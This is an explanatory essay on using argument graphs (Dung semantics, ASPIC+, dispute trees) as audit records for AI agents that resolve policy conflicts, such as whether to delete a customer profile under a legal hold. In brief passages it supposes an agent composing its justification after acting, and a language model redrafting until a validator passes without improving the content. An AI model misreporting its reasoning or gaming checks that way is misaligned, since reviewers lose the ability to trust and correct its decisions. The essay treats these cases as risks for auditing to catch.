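# Argumentation-based explanations as audit trails for AI policy decisions

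## Policy conflicts, argument graphs and what an audit record must allow

An argument graph is a set of arguments with arrows showing which argument attacks which. Computer scientists devised these graphs to model reasoning in which rules clash and exceptions defeat rules, and since the 2000s some have also used them to explain the decisions of AI systems. They have an obvious use in organizations that let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, act under company policy. When policies conflict, an agent has to settle the conflict before it acts, and months later a reviewer on the compliance or audit staff may have to judge whether it did so properly. If the agent stores the graph with its decision, the reviewer has something more definite to work from than a paragraph of prose.

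Take a customer who asks a company to delete their profile. The agent that handles such requests finds five considerations in the company's policies and files:

- **A**: delete the profile, because the privacy policy grants such requests.
- **B**: keep it, because a legal hold covers this customer. B attacks A.
- **C**: the legal department has released the hold. C attacks B.
- **D**: keep it, because the company must hold finance records for seven years. D attacks A.
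- **E**: the profile is not a finance record. E attacks D.

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve material that may serve as evidence in a lawsuit or investigation. An attack is an arrow from one argument to another, and it means that anyone who accepts the first cannot accept the second. B and D attack A, and A would attack them in return if this company did not rank legal holds and retention duties above ordinary privacy requests. Such a stated ranking is called a priority.

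Most people who read the list will conclude that the company should delete the profile. The formal method gives the same answer using a procedure that a machine can run and another person can repeat.

### Computing the outcome by hand

An argument graph, or argumentation framework, is a pair ⟨Args, R⟩, where Args is the set of arguments and R lists the attacks as ordered pairs. For the deletion request, Args = {A, B, C, D, E} and R = {(B, A), (C, B), (D, A), (E, D)}. A rule called a semantics then uses only the attacks, not the wording of the policies, to compute which arguments one may accept.

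A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members. Of the 32 possible sets of the five arguments here, five are admissible: the empty set, {C}, {E}, {C, E} and {A, C, E}. The set {A, C} is not admissible because D attacks A and neither A nor C attacks D.

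The grounded extension is the most cautious set of accepted arguments, and one builds it up in rounds from the arguments that nothing attacks. Write F(S) for the arguments that a set S defends, and start with the empty set:

1. F(∅) = {C, E}. Nothing attacks C or E, so they need no defence.
2. F({C, E}) = {A, C, E}. B and D attack A, but C attacks B and E attacks D.
3. F({A, C, E}) = {A, C, E}. The set has stopped growing, and this is the grounded extension.

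B and D fall, since each has an accepted attacker. The outcome is A: delete.

A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. The deletion graph has only one, {A, C, E}, which is also its grounded extension. The two always coincide in a finite graph without cycles, but they can differ when arguments attack each other in a circle. Suppose the legal department's register still lists the hold as open while an e-mail from the same department reports its release. Call the register entry X, and let X and C attack each other. The grounded extension then shrinks to {E}, because no other argument settles the conflict between X and C. The preferred extensions are now {A, C, E}, which supports deleting the profile, and {B, E, X}, which supports keeping it.

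The choice of semantics is a policy decision, so the audit record must name the semantics used. If there are two preferred extensions and an agent acts on one, it has made a choice that the argument graph does not determine. A deletion may be impossible to undo, which is a good reason to prefer the more cautious grounded semantics. A is not in the grounded extension, so the agent should stop and ask a person which entry is right.

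### Where the method comes from

Phan Minh Dung introduced these definitions in a 1995 paper that connected them with logic programming, game theory and nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys how researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have since used them. One early work it cites, a 2002 paper by Moulin and colleagues, aimed to use explanation and argument to make software agents more persuasive. Persuasion is a somewhat worrying aim for a record that an auditor will read. By 2009 Amgoud and Prade had a method closer to an audit trail, in which a program weighs arguments for and against each option, picks the option whose arguments survive, and presents the argument graph as its explanation.

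An explanation drawn from a graph can take several forms. The simplest is the extension, {A, C, E}, which leaves the reader to work out how its members are related. A sub-graph keeps only the arguments relevant to the one being explained. The best-known kind is the dispute tree, which includes a reply to every objection. A dialogue presents the same exchange as moves by a proponent and an opponent. Other explanations identify a change to the graph that would alter the outcome, such as removing C so that A is no longer accepted. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) classifies explanations by the reader's question. Attributive explanations address why the system reached this outcome, contrastive explanations address why it did not reach another, and actionable explanations address how to obtain a better one.

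Researchers disagree about how much any of this explains. According to Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, in *Argumentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argumentation can show step by step how an AI system reaches a decision. The 2020 survey is more skeptical, holding that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable just because they work with symbols. It cites the history of expert systems, the rule-based advisers of early AI. The first generation could print the rules that had led to a conclusion, but critics found that these traces lacked information about the system's goals and its strategy for solving the problem. Five arguments about a customer profile are easy to follow in any format, but a reviewer could study an equally symbolic graph of eighty arguments for an hour without learning why the company deleted anything.

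### What auditors ask of a record

Financial auditors have had to decide what a record of a judgment should contain because other people later inspect their work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires enough documentation for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The PCAOB adapted this test, at the proposal stage, from a US General Accounting Office documentation standard for government audits.

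The standard applies to auditors and their working papers, not to a company's deletion agent. But as a specification for a decision record, it is better than most of what the AI literature offers, because it is written for an outsider who has to reconstruct and test a decision without help from the people who made it. The standard assumes this outsider is an experienced auditor, defined as someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry. The equivalent for the deletion record is a reviewer who knows what a legal hold is but has never heard of this customer.

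Several of the detailed rules carry over almost word for word:

- Auditors must keep information on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusion. For the deletion record this means that B and D stay in, although both lost. A file that held only A, C and E would contain every accepted argument and still conceal that there had been a dispute.
- They should identify the items they inspected, and for significant contracts include abstracts or copies. "The hold was released" is not enough for C. The record needs the release notice, or at least its number, date and signatory.
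- They must document disagreements within the team on significant matters, and how the team resolved them. If someone overruled the agent, or the register and the e-mail conflicted, that belongs in the file.
- Once the file is complete, nobody may delete anything from it. Additions are possible, but each must show its date, its author and the reason for it.
- Where documentation turns out to be missing, an oral explanation alone does not count as persuasive evidence that the work took place. It can only clarify other written evidence.

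Auditors have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the final file, down from 45, according to a notice published by the SEC, the US securities regulator. The shorter limit leaves less opportunity to tidy up the file. A software agent can close its file before it acts, and there is a practical reason to require this for deletions. The best evidence for E, that the profile is not a finance record, is the profile itself, which nobody can inspect once the agent has deleted it. The record therefore has to preserve enough to support E, such as a list of the data fields and the retention class of each, without preserving the personal data that the customer wanted deleted.

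### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

European law approaches the same problem from the perspective of the people a decision affects. Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use, including certain systems for hiring, credit and the courts. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, clarifies that the deployer, the organization that uses the system, must provide this explanation even where a human takes part in the decision.

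Logging and explaining are different duties, and a company could log an agent's actions thoroughly without being able to explain them. An accurate, tamper-proof log entry showing that the agent called the delete function at 14:02 contains nothing about the legal hold.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties after the technical standards and the national supervisory bodies fell behind schedule. The rules on logging and oversight now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

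The amended AI Act leaves it doubtful what a person could enforce today under Article 86, which grants a right to an explanation. The article stands outside the chapter that the European Union postponed, and the amendment to the timetable does not name it. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* takes the natural reading that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates. Article 86's date was 2 August 2026, so formally the right already applies. But it covers only decisions that rest on high-risk systems from Annex III, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

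The amendments also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, stronger powers over the systems in its exclusive remit. These are most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, together with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office may order operators to explain their systems and to retain the data and documents it considers necessary for judging compliance. Operators risk fines if they supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal demand. The word "incomplete" matters for argument graphs because a graph can be correct in every line and still omit the argument that mattered.

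None of this is likely to apply to an agent that deletes ordinary customer profiles, because Annex III does not list that use. The same agent design would clearly fall under Annex III if it were used for loan applications.

### The case for argumentation as the legal answer

If the law requires explanations that people can understand and contest, argument graphs seem well suited to providing them. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) compare four families of explanation: by example, by rule, by a hybrid of the two, and by argument. They write that explanations by example or by rule cannot be challenged and so fall short of European regulation, whereas argument-based ones are "ideal" for systems that must comply with the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR gives people "meaningful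 information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and a right to contest them. On this view, an argument graph gives people a way to contest a decision, because anyone who disagrees can add an argument and see whether the outcome changes.

The last point is a good one. The rest overreaches. A customer who receives the rule "we keep profiles under legal hold" can challenge it perfectly well, by replying that the hold has ended. An argument graph gives that reply a fixed place and a computed effect, which is a real gain in order and traceability, but it is no precondition for objecting. Nor does anything in the Act name argumentation, or any other technique, as the way to comply. The authors, who work in a mathematics department at the University of Padua, support their thesis with worked examples, and they themselves list empirical validation in courts among the open problems.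 (They also date Article 86 to 2 August 2027, which does not match the amended timetable.)

They also claim that the transparent structure of arguments makes errors in reasoning easier to find. This claim is easy to test, and one of their own examples supports it, though not in the way they intended.

### Recomputation, source check and faithfulness

In the example, a publisher accuses a blogger, Bob, of breaching copyright by quoting from a new book. The graph has nine arguments and nine attacks. The publisher's main claim, H1, is that Bob used the excerpts unlawfully, and Bob's main claim, B1, is that he acted lawfully. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that the preferred semantics accepts the publisher's five arguments, H1 to H5, so the publisher wins.

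No admissible set can contain H1, because B2, the argument that Bob named the title and the author, attacks it and nothing attacks B2. The first round yields B2, H2, H4 and H5. The second adds H3, the argument that the article discouraged people from buying the book, and H3 then defeats B1. The only preferred extension is {B2, H2, H3, H4, H5}, which contains neither main claim, so neither side wins.

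Anyone with the list can establish this by hand in a few minutes, with no knowledge of copyright. This check, called recomputation, tests whether the recorded outcome follows from the recorded graph. If it does not, recomputation cannot show which of the two to correct. According to the authors' summary of Italian law, quotation is permissible if the writer names the source and quotes for criticism or discussion, and both conditions must hold. Naming the source is therefore not a defence by itself, so the graph should not have an arrow from B2 to H1. Without that arrow, H1 survives and the publisher wins, as reported. The error may therefore lie in how the graph represents the law rather than in the verdict.

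To find that out, a reviewer has to read the statute. This is a source check, which confirms that the graph states the policies and facts correctly and leaves out nothing that matters. Omissions are harder to catch than misstatements, because a reviewer can compare C with the release notice line by line, but no document in the file will record a second hold that the agent never looked for.

Even a graph that passes both tests may have played no part in what the agent did. A recorded graph is faithful if it determined the action and was not written afterwards, by a person or a machine, to fit it. Auditors face a similar requirement under the PCAOB standard, which says their documentation must clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed.

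A record can pass any two of these checks and fail the third, as three mishaps with the deletion request show.

| What happened | Recomputation | Source check | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph is right, but the agent's code merely counted arguments, found two for keeping and one for deleting, and kept the profile | fails | passes | passes |
| The legal department released one hold, but a second hold on the same customer was still in force and the agent missed it | passes | fails | passes |
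| A clean-up script deleted the profile for inactivity, and the agent composed the graph afterwards | passes | passes | fails |

The third row is the most troublesome case. The policies did permit the deletion, so the reviewer finds a correct graph and a correct result. But the company still uses a script that deletes profiles without checking for legal holds, and the next customer may well be under one.

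The checks also differ in what the reviewer needs. Recomputation requires only the record, and a program can do it for every decision the agent makes. A source check requires access to the policies, the case files and someone who knows where else to look, so in practice reviewers will do it on samples. Reviewers cannot check faithfulness from the record alone, because a graph that drove the decision can be identical to one made up afterwards. The evidence has to come from the system's design, from logs that establish the order of events, or from experiments that alter an argument and test whether the action changes.

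How faithfully an argument graph records a decision depends most on the system's design. In their survey of argumentative XAI, Čyras and colleagues call an explanation intrinsic when the system itself decides by argumentation, so the graph on file is the one the program evaluated. Other explanations are post-hoc, meaning that someone derives a graph from a system that works differently. A post-hoc graph can still be complete, as in the survey's example of a scheduling program whose problems provably translate into arguments and attacks without loss. It can also be approximate, as when researchers extract rules from a group of neural networks and apply argumentation to those rules. The explanation may then differ from the system in places no one has identified. A graph that a language model writes about its own decision comes with no proof of completeness, however well the arguments read.

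## Building the record from policy clauses, facts and priorities

A reviewer can do a source check only if each argument in the graph traces back to a clause and a fact. Structured argumentation adds the content of the arguments, which Dung's definitions leave out. ASPIC+, a leading framework for structured argumentation, came out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013) explain how it works in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*.

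### From a clause to an argument

An ASPIC+ argument starts from premises, applies a rule to them and reaches a conclusion, which may feed a further rule. A strict rule, written with →, guarantees its conclusion whenever its conditions hold. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, creates only a presumption, which further information can overturn. Most policy clauses are defeasible because they have exceptions, while definitions are usually strict. The deletion request looks like this, with ¬ for "not":

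| Argument | Premise | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer has asked for deletion | d₁: request ⇒ delete | Delete the profile |
| B | The legal department has issued a hold notice | d₂: hold notice ⇒ ¬delete | Do not delete it |
| C | The legal department has issued a release notice | d₃: release notice ⇒ ¬d₂ | Rule d₂ does not apply here |
| D | The profile is a finance record | d₄: finance record ⇒ ¬delete | Do not delete it |
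| E | The profile contains no finance fields | s₁: no finance fields → ¬finance record | The profile is not a finance record |

A rule may have several conditions, and an argument can be built from it only if each condition has support. In the copyright example, naming the source counted as a complete defence. Writing the rule as "source named, purpose is criticism or discussion ⇒ quotation lawful" would have prevented this, because the defence would also have needed support for the second condition.

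Someone still has to translate the clause into the rule, and ASPIC+ leaves the choice of rules entirely to its users. Suppose that, under its privacy policy, the company "normally" grants requests from "verified" customers. The double arrow in d₁ captures "normally", but the rule omits "verified", so the agent will delete a profile for anyone who writes in. The reviewer will find the omission only by comparing d₁ with the clause, whether a person or a language model drafted the rule.

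### Three ways to attack an argument

ASPIC+ allows an attack at each point where an argument can fail:

- **Undermining** contradicts a premise. E undermines D, which assumes that the profile is a finance record.
- **Undercutting** denies that a rule applies in the case at hand. C undercuts B. The legal department did issue the hold notice, so B's premise is still true, but the release has ended the duty that followed from it.
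- **Rebutting** contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule. B and D both rebut A.

These definitions are still in use. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adopts them for moral choices.

The type of an attack depends partly on the premise's wording. If B started from "a legal hold is in force", C would undermine B by contradicting that premise. The type matters because, in ASPIC+, a ranking can block an attack on a premise or a conclusion but never an undercut. If B used that premise, the company would also have to say whether it trusts the release notice or the hold register more. X and C clashed in the previous section because nobody had said which source the company trusted more.

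Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, object to the special treatment of undercuts. They argue that, in law, anyone who claims that a norm does not apply has to give reasons. Their system, LeSAC, therefore has no undercuts, and anyone who wants to set a norm aside must put forward a competing norm that rests on a higher-ranked principle. For C, the principle might be that the department that imposes a hold may also end it. ASPIC+ does not require such a principle, but a reviewer is likely to ask for one, since a release ends a duty to preserve evidence.

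LeSAC also treats every fact in its knowledge base as accepted, so it has no undermining either, and E would have nothing to attack. Someone would have to decide whether the profile is a finance record before the graph was built, and the graph would not show the dispute.

### How a priority directs an arrow

A and B have contradictory conclusions, so each rebuts the other. A rebuttal succeeds unless the argument it targets ranks strictly above the argument making it. If the hold rule d₂ ranks above the deletion rule d₁, B's rebuttal succeeds and A's fails, leaving only an arrow from B to A. Without a ranking, both rebuttals succeed and there is an arrow in each direction.

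The user supplies the ranking, which appears in neither clause, and ASPIC+ accepts almost any choice. The arrow from B to A therefore reflects a policy judgment, made by some person or committee, that preserving evidence matters more than granting a customer's request.

An error in it is easy to miss. The table gives the grounded outcome for each possible ranking, with the rest of the example unchanged.

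| Ranking | Hold released (C in the graph) | Hold still in force (no C) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold rule above deletion rule | Delete | Keep |
| No ranking | Delete | Undecided |
| Deletion rule above hold rule | Delete | Delete |

Once the legal department releases the hold, C defeats B and the ranking makes no difference. A reviewer who examines only this customer's file could therefore approve a system that has the ranking backwards. That system would destroy evidence when a customer with a live hold asked for deletion. Reviewers have to check rankings against the documents that authorize them, separately from the individual decisions.

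The record should also keep attacks that a preference ranking has blocked. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, Modgil and Prakken (2018) revise the definition of a conflict-free set so that two contradictory arguments cannot belong to the same set even if one of the attacks between them is blocked. A reviewer also needs to see the blocked attack, because a lone arrow from B to A looks like a fact about the two clauses. Only the blocked arrow from A to B shows that someone had to choose between them.

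### Who sets the ranking

Lawyers have old principles for choosing between conflicting norms. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) lists three, which favor the norm from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the later norm (*lex posterior*) and the more specific norm (*lex specialis*). A legislator can also rank two norms explicitly.

The principles can conflict. In the paper's example, Charlie, the immigrant son of an Italian, applies to join the Italian army under a 1992 law. The army rejects him, citing Article 51 of the constitution, which is the higher norm. His lawyer replies that the 1992 law deals specifically with foreigners who enlist to gain citizenship. Both sides accept the same facts and norms, so the outcome depends only on which principle the court prefers.

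A company can get into the same position without noticing. If it reissued its privacy policy last spring and its legal hold procedure dates from 2025, *lex posterior* favours deletion, while *lex specialis* favours the hold because it covers only named customers. Besides stating that legal holds take precedence, the record therefore has to name the person who decided this, the authority they had, and the principle or explicit decision they relied on.

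The record also needs the date of the ranking. Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, distinguish checking an action afterwards, as judges and internal auditors do, from choosing one beforehand. People who have to justify an action after the fact are expected to adopt a reading of the law that makes the action lawful, whether or not they agree with it. A ranking that someone entered after the deletion deserves suspicion for the same reason.

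Ceci and Bianculli add that priorities between rules do not explain every choice, because people also weigh values and risks. If the fine for riding a bus without a ticket is €10 and the chance of being caught is 10%, a purely self-interested passenger will pay only when the ticket costs less than €1. If a company programs an agent to reason this way about privacy fines, a record that lists only clauses and priorities gives the wrong reason for the agent's action.

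### From ranked rules to ranked arguments

Even an agreed ranking of rules does not determine every arrow, because an argument may use several rules of different rank. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a puzzle about a corporal with orders from three officers. The Captain wants the heat on in winter. The Major, who outranks the Captain, wants the window closed in winter. The Colonel, who outranks both, wants the window open whenever the heat is on.

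One argument runs from winter through the Captain's order to heat, and from heat through the Colonel's order to an open window. The other runs from winter through the Major's order to a closed window. They rebut each other, and there are two common ways to rank them:

- The **last-link** principle compares the final rule in each argument. The Colonel outranks the Major, so the corporal opens the window.
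- The **weakest-link** principle compares the lowest-ranked rule in each. The Major outranks the Captain, so the window stays closed.

The orders and ranks are the same in both cases, but the arrow points the other way, so an auditor cannot recompute the result from a record that omits the principle.

Modgil and Prakken report the view that the last-link principle suits legal and other normative rules, while the weakest-link principle suits chains of factual generalizations, in which doubt about any step weakens the result. Suppose the deletion agent had classified the profile as a finance record by a rule of thumb that ranks below d₁, and then applied the retention rule d₄, which ranks above d₁. It would keep the profile under the last-link principle but delete it under the weakest-link principle. This case mixes a guess about facts (the rule of thumb) with policy rules (d₁ and d₄), so neither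 recommendation clearly covers it, and the company has to choose a principle in advance.

LeSAC derives its arrows from principles. It ties each norm to a legal or ethical principle, ranks the principles, and by default compares the principles behind the last norms. In one of Yu and Lu's examples, an autonomous car carries a passenger and a dog. The principle that protects citizens' lives ranks above those that protect life in general and property, so the duty to protect the passenger prevails.

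By definition, a LeSAC explanation contains the norms used, the principles behind the last of them, and the ordering among those principles. This is close to what an auditor needs, but it covers only accepted arguments. The explanation for protecting the passenger lists two norms and the principle about citizens' lives but does not mention the dog. A company that adopted this format would have to add the losing argument and the ranking that defeated it.

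Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, instead resolve conflicts by time. They prove that the later of two directly conflicting norms always wins where the two overlap. If someone says "you must help cook on Monday" and later "you cannot help cook in the morning", their calculus concludes that helping on Monday morning is forbidden. This is a sensible way to track one person who changes their mind, but it would be dangerous in a company with several policy owners, because a routine reissue of the privacy policy would override every earlier legal hold that conflicts with it. The formulas include a time but no rank for whoever issued the norm.

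### A filled-in entry

With invented names and numbers, the entry for argument B and its attack on A might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Argument B** | Do not delete the profile |
| Clause | Legal Hold Procedure, clause 4.2, version 3.1, in force since 1 February 2025 |
| Rule as coded | d₂: hold notice ⇒ ¬delete |
| Fact | The legal department issued hold LH-0417 on this customer on 3 March 2026 |
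| Source of the fact | Hold register, entry LH-0417, read on 5 October 2026 at 14:00, copy on file |
| Result | Rejected; C undercuts it |
| **Attack B → A** | Rebuts the conclusion "delete" |
| Blocked attack | A → B |
| Priority | P-7: d₂ above d₁ |
| Owner and authority | General counsel, 12 March 2025, under section 2 of the information governance charter |
| Basis | Explicit ranking |
| Time of computation | 5 October 2026, 14:01 |
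| Software and settings | Reasoner 2.3.0, rule file 118, grounded semantics, last link |

The version numbers matter because a reviewer who opens the record a year later will find a newer procedure on the intranet and perhaps a newer rule file on the server. The owner's line is likely to be the hardest to fill in. If nobody can fill it in, a programmer probably chose the ranking while writing the rule file.

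### Moghaddam's compliance-by-construction design

Filling in such entries by hand for every decision would take far too long. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes having a language model draft them and a conventional program, the validator, control which drafts enter the record.

The process starts by organizing the case data into a graph of people, events and relationships, which it uses to retrieve relevant documents. The model then drafts an argument graph with six types of node: claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainties. It must follow a fixed format and refer to the retrieved documents by identifier. The validator accepts the draft only if it meets five conditions:

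1. Every claim has a link to at least one piece of evidence, or a label that marks it as an assumption for a person to approve.
2. All evidence comes from authorized types of source and within the permitted scope for data use.
3. For each type of main claim, the required subclaims and procedural steps are present.
4. No two claims conflict directly, unless the graph shows the conflict as a rebuttal or attack.
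5. Every node the model wrote has links to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

If a draft fails, the validator lists the violations. The system may then retrieve new evidence, have the model redraft the argument, or ask a person to correct it, before running the checks again. It stores the graph of an accepted draft with a provenance ledger, which records how the graph was made. The ledger follows PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. For argument C, the release notice would be an entity, the model's drafting an activity, and the employee who approved the draft an agent.

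Moghaddam's central claim is that unsupported claims cannot enter the record. This is true if "unsupported" means "without a link". Suppose the hold in question is LH-0417, but the model supports C with a genuine release notice for LH-0471, which concerns another customer. The claim has its evidence link, the notice comes from an authorized source, the required steps are present, no other claim contradicts it, and the ledger is complete. The validator therefore accepts the draft, and the company deletes a profile that is still under hold.

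The paper acknowledges that grounding a claim in a source does not guarantee that the claim is correct, but it also says that hallucinated claims, those a model makes up, cannot reach the final record without review. The misread notice is a counterexample unless a person happens to check that link. A validator with a well-written rule set would compare the hold numbers, but someone has to think of each such comparison beforehand, and many clauses cannot be checked by matching numbers.

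The repair loop also carries a risk that a model redrafting until it satisfies the validator may produce a document that passes but is no better. The number of attempts would help a reviewer judge whether this had happened, but the published algorithm emits the provenance record only for a draft that has passed. A company that builds the system should therefore keep the rejected drafts as well.

The design's largest gap in handling policy conflicts is that it does not resolve them. The fourth condition requires a graph to show conflicts, but the paper specifies neither priorities nor a semantics to determine which claim prevails, and it leaves richer models of conflicting claims to future work. A valid graph could contain both A and B without settling whether the agent may delete the profile. ASPIC+ or a similar framework would have to supply the priorities and semantics.

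Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples and an analysis of its guarantees, but not with a trial on real cases. It is therefore unknown how often the validator would accept a wrong link, how many rounds of repair a typical draft would need, or whether auditors would find errors faster. One of the paper's research questions is which constraints help most, and only an experiment could answer it.

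### What happens before and after the graph

Moghaddam builds on two earlier proposals, from a research group at the University of Cambridge, to record more than the reasoning behind a decision. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) start from English administrative law, in which courts review how officials reached a decision as well as the result. They argue that explanations of a model often miss the source of a problem, which may lie in the system's purpose or in the assumptions of the people who commissioned it. For the deletion agent, relevant records would include who approved automatic deletion, how they tested it, and who handles complaints. Developers may leave these out because they don't realize anyone will need them, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity.

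They also warn against recording everything. Too much information can hide what matters, and an incomplete record can lead an investigator to look for a fault in the wrong place. A perfect graph of an undocumented process could mislead a reviewer in the same way, by drawing attention to the graph's arrows instead of the underlying process.

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) focus on the data. Decision provenance records the chain of inputs to a decision and the effects that follow from it, across all the systems and organizations involved. They point out that people usually lose track of data once it moves between systems or companies. For example, the hold register might be a nightly copy of a database at an outside law firm. A hold placed in the morning would then be missing at 14:00, even though the agent read the register correctly. After the decision, the customer's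 profile may remain with a marketing contractor that never received the instruction to delete it. The argument graph doesn't show either problem, though a customer would have reason to complain about both.

Neither Cambridge paper measures whether such records improve reviews, but they make a good case that a graph should link to these wider records. Moghaddam's ledger supplies many of the technical links. But none of his five conditions covers who wrote the policy constraints or on whose authority, which a reviewer needs to know to judge the arrow from B to A.

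### When an ordered log would do

All this costs effort, and many companies already have something simpler: a list of rules in order of priority and a log of how the system went through them. For the deletion request the log might say:

1. Legal hold: notice LH-0417 found, release notice found, rule does not apply.
2. Finance retention: no finance fields found, rule does not apply.
3. Deletion request: found, rule applies, delete.

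A reviewer could learn as much from these three lines as from the graph if the lines had the same sources and version numbers attached, and more people could read them. A formal result from Liao and colleagues is consistent with this. They define a procedure called Greedy, which repeatedly applies the highest-ranked applicable rule that does not contradict the results so far. They show that if the rules are ranked in a single order with no ties, an argument graph using the weakest-link principle reaches the same conclusions as Greedy, so the graph is another way of presenting the same decision.

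The graph becomes more useful when exceptions have exceptions. Suppose a trainee without authority signed the release notice, and the general counsel later confirmed it. The graph gains one argument that attacks C and another that attacks that argument, and everything else stays in place. In the ordered list, the hold rule becomes "hold issued, unless released, unless the signatory lacked authority, unless counsel confirmed the release". A log that reports only that the rule did not apply doesn't show which of these exceptions decided the matter. Engineers could log every condition and how it relates to the others, but that would mean building most of an argument graph.

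A more common problem is that several independent objections apply at once. If the hold is still in force and the profile really is a finance record, many rule engines would stop at the first rule that applies and log only "legal hold: keep". When the legal department releases the hold a year later, an employee who reads the log sees no remaining reason to keep the profile. The graph would still contain D as a reason, with nothing attacking it.

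An ordered list also ranks every pair of rules, even if the legal and privacy departments have never agreed on which of their policies takes precedence. The system then follows the order in the file, and the log doesn't show that the departments disagree. In a graph, A and B attack each other if neither has been given priority, and under the grounded semantics the agent has to stop and ask.

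## Extracting a dispute tree for one decision

A company's argument graph may contain hundreds of arguments, of which only a few are relevant to the deletion that a reviewer wants to check. A dispute tree presents those few as an exchange between an imaginary proponent, who defends the decision, and an imaginary opponent, who raises every objection in the graph. Dung, Kowalski and Toni described such trees in 2006, and Dung, Mancarella and Toni connected them with admissible sets in 2007.

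### Building the tree

Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, give the rules of construction:

1. The root is a proponent node that contains the argument in question.
2. Every argument that attacks a proponent node appears directly below it as an opponent node.
3. Each opponent node has at most one proponent node below it, and that node's argument attacks the opponent's.

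For the original deletion request the tree looks like this:

- Proponent: delete the profile, because the customer asked (A)
  - Opponent: keep it, because a legal hold covers this customer (B)
    - Proponent: the legal department has released the hold (C)
  - Opponent: keep it, because it is a finance record (D)
    - Proponent: it is not a finance record (E)

Nothing attacks C or E, so both branches stop there.

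The opponent may use every attack, because a single unanswered objection defeats a decision, but the proponent gives only one reply to each, because one good reply is enough. A program can therefore check a stored tree for completeness by comparing it with the graph. If an argument attacks the proponent's argument A in the graph but is missing from the row below A in the tree, the tree omits an objection.

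A dispute tree is admissible if every opponent node has exactly one reply, rather than at most one, and no argument appears on both sides. An agent that relied on the hold register to answer B, but dismissed the same register as unreliable to answer D, would break the second condition. Dung, Mancarella and Toni proved that the proponent's arguments in an admissible tree, here {A, C, E}, form an admissible set, and that every member of an admissible set has an admissible tree.

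### Finite trees and the grounded extension

An admissible tree must also be finite to show that the decision belongs to the grounded extension. If a tree is finite and every objection in it has a reply, each branch ends with a proponent argument that nothing attacks, such as C or E. These arguments enter the grounded extension in the first round. The proponent arguments above them enter next, because the arguments below have defeated all their attackers, and so on up to the root. This is the hand computation from the first section, read from the leaves upwards. Paulino-Passos and Toni, in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning*, rely on the same fact for a related kind of tree and count only finite trees as explanations.

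Conversely, every argument in the grounded extension of a finite graph has a finite tree, but a poor choice of reply can produce an endless one. Fan and Toni give an example with this structure. It fits the deletion request if the file contains two e-mails as well as the release notice, one dating the end of the hold to May and the other to June. The e-mails contradict each other, but both attack B. If the proponent answers B with the release notice, the branch stops. If the proponent answers with the May e-mail, the opponent objects with the June e-mail, the proponent repeats the May e-mail, and the branch never ends. To avoid giving a sound decision a circular justification, a program that extracts trees should choose replies that entered the grounded extension in an earlier round than the argument they defend.

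### Two trees for opposite decisions

Now suppose the hold is still in force, so C no longer applies, and nobody has ranked the hold rule against the deletion rule. A and B then attack each other, and E still attacks D.

The tree for deleting starts with A. B attacks A, and the only available reply is A again, so the exchange repeats without end. The tree for keeping starts with B and alternates between B and A in the same way. Both trees are admissible because every attack has a reply and neither tree uses the same argument on both sides. The proponent's arguments are {A, E} in the first tree and {B} in the second. The grounded extension is {E}, which leaves both deleting and keeping undecided.

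Since an endless tree can't be printed in full, software is likely to cut it off at the first repetition and turn the rest into sentences, perhaps like these: "The profile qualifies for deletion. A legal hold is a reason to keep it, but the customer's right to deletion overrides that objection." A reviewer can't tell from this text that the reply repeats the original claim, or that the same program could have used the same graph to write an equally complete justification for keeping the profile.

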